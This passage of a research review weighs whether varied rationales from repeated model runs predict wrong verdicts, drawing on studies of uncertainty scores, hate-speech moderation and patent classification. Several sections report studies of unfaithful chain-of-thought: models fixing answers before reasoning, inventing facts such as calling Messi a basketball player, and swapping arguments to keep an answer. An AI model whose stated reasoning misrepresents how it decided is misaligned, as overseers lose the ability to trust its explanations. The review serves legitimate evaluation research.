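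Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness for verdicts than for mathematics, because a verdict has fewer possible wrong answers. Suppose five independent runs are each right 60% of the time. If wrong answers spread evenly over nine alternatives, a unanimous answer is right more than 99.9% of the time. If there is only one alternative, as with refuse or approve, a unanimous answer is right 88% of the time. Runs of the same model are also not independent, and as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out, a model can give the same wrong answer on every sample.

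People also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each choice. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as using factual knowledge or noting that something isn't mentioned. When four people all chose the same label, agreement on the kind of reasoning was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. When the four used three different labels, it was 0.50 and 0.54. In the second dataset, people's reasons differed almost as much when they agreed on the label as when they did not. Some of this was personal habit. One annotator drew on background inferences in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. These figures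 show that varied reasons are ordinary among competent judges, but they are not a baseline for a model, because repeated runs of one model don't reflect the habits of different people.

How much the reasons vary also depends on the rule being applied. One fault is enough to refuse an application, but approval usually requires every condition to hold, so an accurate model will tend to give varied reasons for refusals and similar ones for approvals. The application with the most real faults may therefore have the most scattered reasons, even though its refusal is the least likely to be wrong. Parulekar and colleagues found a similar effect on a logic benchmark with the labels true, false and uncertain. Many different explanations can justify "uncertain", and on questions where that was the right answer, their preference for shared steps overturned nine correct majority votes and corrected one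 wrong one. The preference also didn't help on stories, where correct traces tended to take distinct approaches.

Different reasons for the same decision are reassuring only if one can be wrong without the others also being wrong. Suppose each of the five faults in the tenancy application has an even chance of being genuine and enough to justify refusal. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one fault justifies the refusal is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. But if the model has mixed up two applicants' files, all five reasons fail. Separate mistakes can also lead to the same wrong answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a method that generates reasoning that could lead to a pupil's wrong answer and keeps one example of each underlying misconception. Because the method starts from the wrong answer, it shows that different mistakes can lead to the same answer, but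 not how often they do.

### When the reasons come after the verdict

Both accounts assume that the reasons are related to how the model reaches its verdict. If the model settles on a refusal before it writes any reasons, the scatter may reflect only how many ways there are to justify a refusal.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether five small models had settled on an answer before reasoning through four yes-or-no tasks. They trained a simple classifier to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a "yes" case above a "no" case, exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 pairings of model and task. In 18 of the 20 pairings, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers.

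They also pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer. The models often switched to that answer and sometimes invented facts to support it. One altered model, for example, supported its new answer to a question about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

The account does not fit every task, however. On logical deduction, where written reasoning often improved accuracy, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. On a task about anachronisms, where the models hardly needed their reasoning, inserting a misleading rationale still reversed more than half of the answers in every model. A model may therefore follow a supplied reason even when its own reasons make little difference. This raises a concern about Becker and Soatto's method, which feeds explanations back to the model. If each explanation merely argues for a verdict the model had already chosen, the method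 may do little more than count votes indirectly. In their tests, explanations written before the answer worked better than those written after it on all five datasets.

Larger models also fit their reasons to their answers at times. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined pairs of questions where models altered the facts or changed their argument to give the same answer to both versions. Models switched arguments in a median of 45% of the unfaithful pairs. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations on average help others predict what the models will do. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, compared with about 15% from two small models.

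A middle position is that the written reasoning influences the answer but has itself been biased by something outside the text. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then copied its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, although the reasoning contained no mention of the hint.

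A flawed rationale can also accompany a sound verdict. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a second model call the same evidence and proposed answer each time and changed only the rationale. Corrupting the rationale changed the final answer in 2% to 30% of examples and changed the judgment of whether the evidence supported the answer in 34% to 55%.

#### How an unfaithful rationale could still predict an error

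Reasons that play no part in a decision could still scatter more when the decision is wrong, because an unfamiliar case might cause both the scatter and the error. Suppose all the samples from the agency's model refuse each of 1,000 applications. The refusals are wrong in 30% of the 200 unfamiliar cases and 5% of the 800 familiar ones. If the reasons scatter in 80% of the unfamiliar cases and 30% of the familiar ones, the error rate is 15% where they scatter and about 7% where they agree.

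Scattered reasons could just as easily accompany fewer errors. The model may offer many stock objections to a familiar kind of application but repeat a single reason when the application is unfamiliar. If the two scatter rates are swapped, the error rate is about 7% where the reasons scatter and 17% where they agree. The argument from a common cause does not establish which pattern will hold, so only data on real errors can show which one does.

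Scatter among a model's reasons might track how unsure the model is without tracking whether it is wrong. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found this pattern for one form of unfaithfulness, which is a different measure from scatter. They measured how far a model's answer depended on earlier steps that its written logic did not require. Answers that depended more on such steps were consistently more uncertain, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets, but this dependence had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct. For their largest model, the reported effects correspond to AUROCs of 0.44 on two mathematics sets and 0.63 on questions that combine several facts.

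### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly when every sample reaches the same verdict. One test compares how often such verdicts are wrong when the reasons vary and when they agree. In another, the agency corrects one fault that the rationales cite, such as a gap in the address history, and runs the application again.

| Account | Errors where one verdict has many reasons | Effect of correcting one cited fault |
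|---|---|---|
| The verdict depends on the reason | More than where the reasons agree | Some runs switch to approval |
| Several reasons are each enough | No more than where the reasons agree, perhaps fewer | The refusal stands on the other faults |
| The reasons come after the verdict | More, fewer or the same, depending on which cases attract varied justifications | No fixed relation to how often the rationales cited the fault |

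If decisions with scattered reasons were wrong more often, that would support using scatter as a warning. It would not show that the reasons determine the verdict, since something else could cause both the scatter and the errors. The editing test is better suited to that question. The error rate matters more for deciding which cases to send to people, because scatter can be a useful warning even if nobody knows why it accompanies errors.

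A fair comparison also has to account for the number of real faults in each application. If most applications in the scattered group have five real faults and most in the uniform group have one, the scattered group will contain fewer wrongful refusals because its applications have more faults, not because of how the model reasons. Comparing refusals with the same number of documented faults would remove most of that difference.

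## Does rationale disagreement predict errors better than split verdicts or stated confidence?

On the evidence so far, rationale disagreement probably doesn't predict errors better than split verdicts do. Ye and colleagues found that split verdicts predicted errors about as well as rationale disagreement, or better, depending on how they measured the disagreement. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for split answers. Rationale disagreement predicted errors better than stated confidence in some comparisons and worse in others. Neither team studied decisions on people's cases or examined a sizeable set of unanimous verdicts, where rationale disagreement would add the most information.

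### Checking the steps of mathematics solutions

Ye and colleagues had a model check worked solutions to 150 competition problems. For each step, the model wrote a rationale and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the step contained a mistake. Human annotators had found mistakes in 129 of the 1,152 steps. The researchers took one check at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's decision and compared it with the human label. They computed the uncertainty scores from ten samples, drawn separately at a temperature of 1, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

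Verdict entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.680 across the five runs, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.017. Embedding scatter had a mean AUROC of 0.661 (SD 0.029) with MiniLM and 0.616 (SD 0.011) with NV-Embed. Verdict entropy and MiniLM scatter roughly tied, since the gap of 0.019 between them is smaller than the SD of the MiniLM score. The gap between verdict entropy and NV-Embed scatter is 0.064, about three times the SD expected for a difference between two runs (√(0.017² + 0.011²) ≈ 0.020). These SDs cover only the randomness in the sampling, and a different set of 150 problems could also have changed the results.

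To compute the verdict entropy in this comparison, Ye and colleagues read off the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" after each rationale, and averaged them over the ten samples. This measure is more detailed than a vote count. If all ten samples say "no", a vote count gives an entropy of 0, however probable each "no" was. With probabilities, the entropy is 0.06 nats if each "no" has a probability of 0.99, and 0.61 if each has a probability of 0.7. A version that only counted verdicts did worse, but Ye and colleagues give no AUROC for it. An agency whose provider hides these probabilities therefore can't tell from this study whether scatter would predict errors better than the vote count, which it could still compute.

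The scatter score also indirectly measures disagreement among the verdicts, which probably accounts for part of its 0.661. The model returned each check in a fixed format, with the reasoning first and then "yes" or "no". Ye and colleagues embedded the generated responses and don't describe removing the verdicts first. Even without the verdict, a rationale that explains a mistake would differ from one that finds none.

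#### A simpler rule would have done better

The model also raised many false alarms. Its checks were reported to be right 77.4% of the time, and its F1 score for finding mistakes was 0.40. F1 is 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms). With 129 real mistakes, these figures imply that the model caught about 87, missed 42 and raised 218 false alarms. Roughly 70% of the steps it flagged were correct, and 5% of the steps it passed contained mistakes.

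Anyone who knew this could ignore both uncertainty scores and review every alarm. Ranking the checks by verdict alone, with alarms first, gives an AUROC of about 0.87.

This imbalance may also explain why scatter predicted errors at all. Alarms, like refusals, may have more varied rationales because each rationale has to identify a fault. If so, alarms would have had more scatter than passes. Since most alarms were wrong, scatter would then have predicted errors better than chance, even if it was unrelated to error within either group. Ye and colleagues report one AUROC for alarms and passes combined, which leaves this possibility open.

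#### The model's own confidence

Ye and colleagues showed the model its decision alongside the ten alternatives and used the probability it gave to the decision being true as a confidence score. This differs slightly from asking for a percentage but serves the same purpose. The AUROC was 0.329, far below chance, because the model tended to give higher probabilities to its wrong checks than to its right ones. Inverting the score would give 0.671, about as good as MiniLM scatter, but an operator would only know to do that after testing the score on cases with known answers.

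#### Does the verdict follow the rationale?

Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the verdict entropy comes from differences between rationales. They took the total entropy and subtracted the average uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the model has written its rationale. The result was almost as useful as the total entropy for deciding which checks to set aside.

The two scores would be close even if the model had settled on each verdict before writing the rationale, so their closeness is not good evidence that the verdict depends on which reason the model happens to write. The verdict can usually be predicted from the finished rationale, since a model that has just written that the sign is wrong will nearly always go on to report a mistake. Suppose half the rationales lead to "yes" with probability 0.98 and the other half lead to "no" with probability 0.98. The total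 entropy is 0.69 nats, and 0.10 remains once the rationale is known, so the two scores are 0.69 and 0.59.

### Five models on eight benchmarks

Chaudhury and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, on eight benchmarks. Five benchmarks tested mathematics, two tested knowledge (MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA), and one asked for facts (HotpotQA). Each model wrote five solutions to each question. The researchers used the same five solutions to compute answer entropy, the average embedding distance between the full solutions, and a confidence score from a checking model.

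Answer entropy predicted errors better than the confidence score or embedding scatter. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its AUROC averaged 0.785 over the five models, compared with 0.667 for confidence and 0.628 for scatter. On Math-Synth, a set of 993 arithmetic problems, the averages were 0.958, 0.803 and 0.667, in the same order. A few of the figures for confidence and scatter are swapped between the paper's two results tables, but the averages rank the same either way. Scatter's AUROC on these two benchmarks varied widely between models, from 0.46, slightly worse than chance, to 0.93.

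Scatter performed better in some cases. For DeepSeek R1 on HotpotQA, it scored 0.852, compared with 0.835 for answer entropy, on a different measure, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

#### What counted as unreliable

The size of the advantage depends largely on how Chaudhury and colleagues defined an unreliable question. They called a question unreliable if any of its five answers was wrong. Two different answers can't both be right, so any question with an answer entropy above 0 is unreliable under this definition. Answer entropy can miss an unreliable question only when the model gives the same wrong answer five times.

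The AUROC then follows from one number. Let s be the share of unreliable questions on which the answers split. Those questions all rank above the reliable ones, and the rest tie with them, so

AUROC = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

An AUROC of 0.958 means the answers split on about 92% of the unreliable questions. On AMC-23, a set of contest problems, answer entropy had a perfect AUROC of 1 for every model, so no model gave the same wrong answer all five times. The formula assumes the program recognises equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The other two scores don't have this built-in link to the outcome.

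The letting agency, however, needs to know whether the verdict it acts on is wrong. If four of five samples correctly refuse an application and one approves it, the case counts as unreliable in this study even though the majority verdict is right.

#### Two handicaps for the other scores

Each of the five solutions came from a different set of instructions: step-by-step work with a self-check, thinking aloud, a Socratic dialogue, a division into sub-problems, or an analogy with simpler cases. An embedding model will represent a dialogue and an analogy differently even when they contain the same argument. This variation in style adds noise to the scatter score, and it would mostly have disappeared if the model had answered the same prompt five times, as it did in the tenancy example.

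The checking model passed or failed each solution and said how confident it was, but the confidence score ignored the pass or fail. A solution that the checker was 95% sure was wrong therefore got the same score as one it was 95% sure was right. This may be why the AUROC fell as low as 0.144, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the AIME-24 contest set. A score that included the pass or fail might have done much better.

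### How stably a model ranks its own solutions

Chaudhury and colleagues' main interest was a different signal, which they call structural uncertainty. It uses the rationales without measuring how far apart they are. The same model that wrote the solutions compares them in pairs, and the score depends on whether its preferences hold steady:

1. The program picks four pairs at random, in such a way that they link all five solutions. The model says which solution in each pair is better.
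2. The program gives each solution a strength θ, chosen to fit those four judgments. The probability that solution i beats solution j is exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)), which also fills in the pairs that the model never compared.
3. PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, turns these probabilities into five shares that add up to 1. A solution gets a larger share if it tends to beat strong rivals.
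4. The program repeats the process five times with new random pairs, for a total of 20 comparisons.

The score has two components. *Within-trial ambiguity* is the entropy of the shares in each trial, averaged over trials, and it is high when the solutions get nearly equal shares within a trial. *Across-trial instability* is the entropy of the averaged shares minus the within-trial ambiguity, and it is high when the solution with the largest share changes from trial to trial.

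For example, with three solutions and two trials, the shares might be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in one trial and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the other. Each trial has an entropy of 0.95 nats, so the ambiguity is 0.95. The averaged shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with an entropy of 1.05, so the instability is 1.05 − 0.95 = 0.10. If both trials had favoured the same solution, the instability would have been 0.

On mathematics, the two components correlated with accuracy in opposite directions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.37 for instability and +0.42 for ambiguity, so answers tended to be correct more often when the solutions were evenly matched. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that such questions have several plausible routes to the answer. A simpler explanation is that when all five solutions are correct, the model has little basis for ranking one above another.

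Ambiguity in how a model ranks its rationales is a poor measure of how much they differ, because the ranking depends on how highly the model rates each one. Given five refusals with five different reasons, the model could rate all the reasons as equally convincing, or it could rate the same one highest every time.

#### What the ranking added

Neither ambiguity nor instability alone predicted errors on MATH-500 as well as answer entropy did. Averaged over the five models, ambiguity had an AUROC of 0.718 and instability 0.635, compared with 0.785 for answer entropy. Combining them with answer entropy improved on entropy alone. Subtracting the entropy from the ambiguity raised the average AUROC to 0.817 on MATH-500 and from 0.958 to 0.974 on Math-Synth. The combinations also helped weaker models on hard contest problems. For Amazon Nova Premier on AMC-23, they raised the area under the accuracy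 curve from 0.584 to as much as 0.718.

On HotpotQA the method failed. The five shares were almost equal in every trial, whether the answers were right or wrong, so they carried no information and only added noise to the combination. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.742 for the combination, compared with 0.839 for answer entropy. Chaudhury and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being too alike, since looking up a fact allows fewer lines of reasoning than solving a problem does. The same might happen with a decision that depends on a fact in the file, such as whether an employer's letter is there.

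As a control, the researchers replaced the models' preferences with random ones on Math-Synth. The ambiguity score's average AUROC dropped from 0.886 to 0.566, so the preferences mattered. DeepSeek R1 was an exception. Its AUROC fell only from 0.896 to 0.743, which suggests that much of its original performance came from some other part of the procedure.

A stronger objection to the combination is that its advantage nearly disappeared under a looser definition of failure. On three of the benchmarks, Chaudhury and colleagues also ran the comparison counting a question as a failure only if fewer than three of its five answers were right. For a yes-or-no verdict, this means the majority was wrong, which is close to the kind of failure an agency would care about. Under the original definition, combining ambiguity with answer entropy beat answer entropy alone in 12 of the 15 pairings of model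 and benchmark. Under the looser one, it won in two, tied in six and lost in seven.

### Weighting answers by their explanations

Becker and Soatto (2024) report the best result for a method that uses rationales, though the models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. They tested their weighted average of answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions about common sense, popular misconceptions, medicine, law and physics.

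On GPT-3.5, the score had an average AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.789 for agreement among five sampled answers. On GPT-4, the figures were 0.859 and 0.801. The model's stated confidence did much worse, at 0.610 on GPT-3.5 and 0.671 on GPT-4.

The large lead on GPT-4 comes from only 100 questions per subject. GPT-4 got 92% of the physics questions right, so the AUROC for physics depends on about eight errors. Results for single subjects also varied considerably with the wording of the prompt that asked for explanations. One wording gave 0.818 on medicine and 0.782 on law, while another gave 0.908 on medicine and 0.713 on law, which is below the 0.768 for answer agreement. On GPT-3.5, which was tested on 250 questions per subject, the lead was only 0.013.

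Becker and Soatto also tested the components of their method separately, on GPT-3.5 only. Weighting by plausibility alone gave an average AUROC of 0.767 across the five subjects, below simple answer agreement. Using the answer probabilities with equal weights gave 0.805, and combining them with the plausibility weights gave 0.811. Most of the method's advantage over simple answer agreement therefore came from the answer probabilities.

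Probabilities would help because they distinguish questions that vote counting scores the same, such as one where every explanation makes the answer almost certain and one where every explanation barely favours it. Ye and colleagues' verdict entropy had the same advantage over a plain count.

This is evidence for sampling several rationales and checking how firmly each one supports the verdict. The score does not measure how much the rationales differ from one another, so the result is not evidence about whether those differences predict errors.

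### How good is vote counting when the target is right?

The near-perfect figures for answer entropy on some mathematics sets do not show what an agency could expect. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) used the more relevant target, whether the majority answer is wrong. They gave 130 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with five samples per prompt. The AUROC of answer entropy ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few mistakes, so its figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.514 to 0.768.

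By type of task, the AUROC was 0.680 on school mathematics, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on instructions about format, such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure overstates how useful the method is, because a program had already checked whether each output obeyed the instruction, and the researchers treated "obeyed" or "disobeyed" as the answer. Anyone with such a program doesn't need a warning signal. The other two figures are a better guide, and they leave a lot of room for another signal to help.

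Arana and colleagues found no real difference between answer entropy and semantic entropy. However, they computed semantic entropy by grouping the final answers, and for answers like these the two calculations are practically the same, so their result is not evidence about rationales.

How well uncertainty about the answer predicts errors also depends on the subject. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of a model's probabilities for a single short answer on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. This is close to vote entropy but needs no repeated sampling. The AUROC for Phi-4 was 0.73 in biology, 0.55 in mathematics and 0.50 in law. Qwen 72B, a much larger model, did better in all three, but its AUROC was still lower in law (0.69) than in biology (0.83). Of these subjects, law is probably the closest to applying an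 agency's rules to a file. If split verdicts are a weak signal there, rationale disagreement could outperform them more easily than in mathematics, but these results don't show whether it would.

Language models are known for overstating their confidence, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they do, especially when trained to follow instructions. Overconfidence need not change how a model ranks cases. If it overstated its confidence by ten points on every case, the order of the cases and the AUROC would stay the same. The low figures in Becker and Soatto's tests are more serious because they show that the model's confidence hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

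### The figures side by side

The figures in this table are AUROCs, averaged over models or subjects where a study had several. They are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ.

| Test | What counted as an error | Scatter of rationales | Split verdicts or answers | Model's confidence | Another method that uses rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
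| Ye and colleagues, checks of mathematics steps | The check was wrong | 0.616 and 0.661 | 0.680 (with probabilities) | 0.329 | None |
| Chaudhury and colleagues, MATH-500 | Any of five answers was wrong | 0.628 | 0.785 | 0.667 | 0.817 (ranking plus answer entropy) |
| Chaudhury and colleagues, Math-Synth | Any of five answers was wrong | 0.667 | 0.958 | 0.803 | 0.974 (ranking plus answer entropy) |
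| Becker and Soatto, GPT-3.5 | The answer was wrong | Not tested | 0.789 | 0.610 | 0.802 (weighted explanations) |
| Becker and Soatto, GPT-4 | The answer was wrong | Not tested | 0.801 | 0.671 | 0.859 (weighted explanations) |
| Arana and colleagues, four models | The majority answer was wrong | Not tested | 0.643 to 0.799 | Not tested | None |

Rationale disagreement predicts errors better than chance on average, but worse than split verdicts in every row that has both. The methods in the last column do better than split verdicts. They ask the model to judge its rationales or to answer again after reading them, and none of them measures how much the rationales differ. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

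*VERDICT* (2026), a method for checking reasoning about text and images step by step, found high disagreement 1.4 to 1.6 times as often in steps that led to wrong answers as in steps that led to right ones, and describes the signal as moderate. How well such a ratio predicts errors depends on how common high disagreement is. If it occurred in 20% of the steps that led to right answers and 30% of those that led to wrong ones, using it as a warning would give an AUROC of only 0.55. If the rates were 50% and 75%, the AUROC would be 0.625.

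### Filtering patents by the stability of rationales

Patent classification looks more like the agency's problem, because the model has to assign codes to documents and justify them. In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025) had a large model write three rationales per patent. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the three, which is one minus the scatter score that Ye and colleagues used. They used it to choose which patents to train a smaller model on, not to catch the large model's errors.

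Yoo and colleagues averaged three measures into a trust score: stability, a comparison of the rationale with the definition of the assigned code, and a separate model's judgment of whether the rationale supported the code. They trained the small model only on patents that scored above 0.9, then left each measure out of the score in turn to see what it contributed.

Leaving out stability barely changed the overall result. Micro-F1, which pools all the assigned codes, fell from 0.960 to 0.957, less than the 0.006 variation between runs of the full method. The share of patents with exactly the right set of codes stayed at 93.0%. Macro-F1, which gives rare codes the same weight as common ones, fell from 0.404 to 0.359. Yoo and colleagues conclude that stability mainly helps with rare categories, where the large model's rationales vary more. That is plausible, but changing the filter also changes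 which patents remain for training, and how many, and a rare code with few examples would be sensitive to any such change.

The result for stability alone is harder to interpret. Yoo and colleagues report a Micro-F1 of 0.932 and a Macro-F1 of 0.354, the same figures they give for another method, which samples five rationales and keeps those whose codes agree with the majority vote. Stability measures how similar the reasons are, while the other method counts labels, so results identical to three decimals suggest that both entries come from the same experiment. The paper doesn't make clear which method produced them.

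Three annotators with experience of patent examination also rated 1,000 rationales for consistency, relevance and plausibility. Stability had a correlation of 0.623 with their ratings, slightly higher than either of the other two parts. This is the study's most encouraging figure for using scatter, since it suggests that similar rationales tend to be better. But the annotators rated the rationales, not whether the codes were correct. The prompt also told the model to explain why it had chosen each code, so rationales for different codes would have differed anyway. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of stable rationales or test whether unstable ones predict a wrong code.

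### Comparisons that hold the verdict fixed

Few studies compare rationales among samples with the same verdict and then check whether differences between them predict errors. Wawer and Chudziak separate cases by whether the verdicts agree, but they predict disagreement among human annotators rather than errors.

Chaudhury and colleagues come closest to answering this question, with four worked examples in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer five times. Two were arithmetic problems, and on one of them all five solutions mishandled a row of minus signs and arrived at −99,999 instead of 100,001. Across-trial instability was 0.035 for this wrong answer and 0.001 for the correct answer to the other problem, so instability gave a warning that the unanimous votes did not. The other two examples were HotpotQA questions, one answered correctly and one incorrectly, and instability was below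 0.001 for both.

Even the successful warning had little to do with the mistake. When the model compared two of the five flawed solutions, it preferred one in some trials and the other in others, citing clarity in both cases. Most of its preferences were weak. The disagreement seems to have been over which solution was better presented, and the model seems not to have detected that all five were wrong. Four examples chosen as illustrations can't show how often this kind of warning would be right.

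The lack of such comparisons matters because scatter can score well without predicting errors any better than split verdicts do. Suppose the agency's model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. The verdicts split on 200 applications, 60 of which are errors, and are unanimous on the other 800, 40 of which are errors. Suppose also that the rationales scatter more on every split application than on any unanimous one, but that scatter is otherwise unrelated to error. Scatter would then have an AUROC of about 0.72, higher than either scatter score in Ye and colleagues' study. Among the 800 unanimous applications, however, its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would not help find the 40 errors there.

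Testing whether rationale disagreement adds information beyond split verdicts would require calculating its AUROC on unanimous cases alone. Refusals and approvals would need separate calculations, since one kind of verdict may attract both more varied reasons and more mistakes. The test would also need many cases. With 2,000 unanimous refusals, 5% of them wrong, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.03, so a score of 0.55 would be hard to tell from chance. Someone would have to establish the right decision for all 2,000.

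## What does it mean when the verdicts agree but the reasons scatter?

When a model reaches the same verdict for different reasons, the variation has no settled meaning. In a study of hate-speech moderation, the reasons varied most on the posts that people disagreed about least, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. In a study of medical questions, a score based partly on variation in the reasons helped find unanimous answers that were wrong. Both results can hold because the first concerns disagreement among people and the second concerns the model's mistakes.

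### The four combinations

Wawer and Chudziak, whose routing rules depend on whether the verdicts agree and the reasons are similar, name and interpret the four combinations as follows:

| | Verdicts agree | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons similar | Convergent agreement: the case looks straightforward | Convergent disagreement: the samples raise the same considerations but weigh them differently |
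| Reasons different | Divergent agreement: separate routes lead to one decision | Divergent disagreement: the samples interpret the case differently, perhaps because it is ambiguous or lacks context |

The tenancy refusal is a divergent agreement because it has one verdict and five reasons. Wawer and Chudziak's example of convergent disagreement is a post complaining that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what others had built. Their five agents all discussed the vague reference to a group, the harsh wording and the political context, but two voted to remove the post and three to keep it.

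Sorting cases this way takes two cut-offs. In their October 2026 study, Wawer and Chudziak counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five agents voted the same way. They counted the reasons as similar if the average cosine similarity of the ten pairs of rationales was at least 0.72. They fixed the first cut-off in advance and chose the second because it best identified posts that divided human annotators in a separate set of 200. "Agreement" therefore includes four-to-one votes as well as unanimous ones, where rationales can add the most.

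### One label, several reasons

Tajik and colleagues sorted 9,746 pairs of judgments on tutoring dialogue into the same four groups. In each pair, two agents with different personalities, both built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B, labelled the same passage. The similarity of their reasoning correlated at 0.54 with whether their labels matched.

| | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
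| More similar reasoning | 4,598 (47%) | 275 (3%) |
| Less similar reasoning | 2,193 (23%) | 2,680 (28%) |

The labels matched 94% of the time when the reasoning was more similar and 45% of the time when it was less similar. Similar reasoning was therefore a much better predictor of matching labels than dissimilar reasoning was of differing ones.

The 23% of pairs with matching labels but different rationales is less informative than it looks, because most of it follows from where the line between more and less similar reasoning was drawn. Both rows of the table add up to 4,873, so the line was evidently the median. The labels differed in only 2,955 pairs. Even if all of those had fallen in the less similar half, filling it would have taken another 1,918 pairs with matching labels, or 20% of the total.

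Two human coders read 120 pairs of rationales that gave different reasons for the same label, 15 pairs for each of eight labels. These were extreme examples, with similarities between 0.55 and 0.78, while the average for the whole group was 0.92. Many of the rationales pointed to different things that one label covers. For "guiding feedback", some said the tutor was confirming a right answer, others correcting a mistake, and others explaining a step. For "greeting", they cited check-ins, apologies and goodbyes. Some differences had little to do with the passage. One agent might argue from the label's definition while the other quoted the tutor's words.

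These pairs mostly look harmless. A broad label can apply for several reasons, just as any of several faults can justify a refusal. But the coders were looking for points relevant to teaching, not checking whether the labels were right, and they dropped two of the eight labels because the rationales raised no such points. Trained annotators had already labelled the passages, so the same data could be used to check whether labels with scattered rationales were wrong more often.

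Tajik and colleagues found a link between how much the rationales scattered and how well human coders agreed. Similarity between rationales was consistently high for "greeting" and "encouragement", where the human kappas were 0.85 and 0.80. It varied more for labels such as "checking understanding", where the kappa was 0.60. This comparison covers only eight labels and includes pairs of agents that chose different labels, so it is better evidence of which labels are vague than of which decisions are unreliable.

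The coders also read 45 pairs with different labels but nearly identical reasoning, and these looked more like close calls. For the remark "All right, we got two", one agent chose "encouragement" and the other "instruction". One coder found that in 9 of 22 cases, an agent's reasoning had mentioned the other agent's label as a possibility, with words such as "could be".

#### Within-label variation among people

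Researchers who study human annotation use the term *within-label variation* for cases where annotators choose the same label but explain it differently. *LiTEx* (2025), a scheme for classifying explanations, shows that this variation can be hard to detect. Two annotators can highlight the same words in a text and explain their choice differently, or highlight different words and give the same explanation. A program that compared only which facts each rationale cites would miss some of this variation.

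The same person can also keep a label and change the reason. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people judge each of 225 statements twice, first against a photo caption and later against the photograph. The researchers compared each person's two explanations for the 170 statements where the pattern of disagreement had changed, 850 pairs in all. The person kept the same label in 391 pairs, and in 157 of those (about 40%) gave a different reason.

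A photograph contains details that a caption leaves out, so giving a new reason was often appropriate. An agency gives the model the same documents on every run, so these figures, like those from Hong and colleagues, can't serve as a baseline for a model.

### Scattered reasons marked the least contested posts

Wawer and Chudziak's October study compared the four combinations with human disagreement on 1,000 posts from a hate-speech collection that keeps every annotator's rating. They measured human disagreement as the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The five agents ran on GPT-5.4 Nano, and their assigned concerns were harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law.

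| Verdicts | Reasons | Posts | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Differ | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Differ | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

The posts in the first row were much less contested than those in the second, the opposite of what we would expect if scattered reasons were a warning. When the verdicts differed, posts with scattered reasons were also less contested, but by a smaller margin. Whether the verdicts agreed mattered most. Average human disagreement was 0.38 for all posts with agreed verdicts and 0.74 for all posts with split ones.

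The comparison between the first two rows depends on only 41 posts with similar reasons. The team's earlier work found a difference in the same direction, but it adds little independent support because it used the same collection and the same five concerns. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* used the model DeepSeek-V3 on 600 posts. Human disagreement averaged 0.36 for the 131 posts with agreed verdicts and different reasons, and 0.67 for the 23 with agreed verdicts and similar reasons. Wawer and Chudziak reused that set-up in a second paper and got 0.35 and 0.64, with slightly different numbers of posts in each group. The earlier study also found no significant difference between the two groups with split verdicts. Four levels of human disagreement were expected, but the results showed only two, one for agreed verdicts and one for split verdicts.

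#### Why similar reasons might go with contested posts

The agents' instructions probably account for much of the scatter, since each agent will write about the concern it was told to stress, such as the law or harm. The agents gave different reasons for 83% of the posts in this study. A harmless post may leave each agent with nothing to discuss except its assigned concern. A slur or a threat gives all five the same words to quote, which would make their rationales more alike, and people may also disagree more about how severe such posts are. This explanation is a guess that Wawer and Chudziak did not test.

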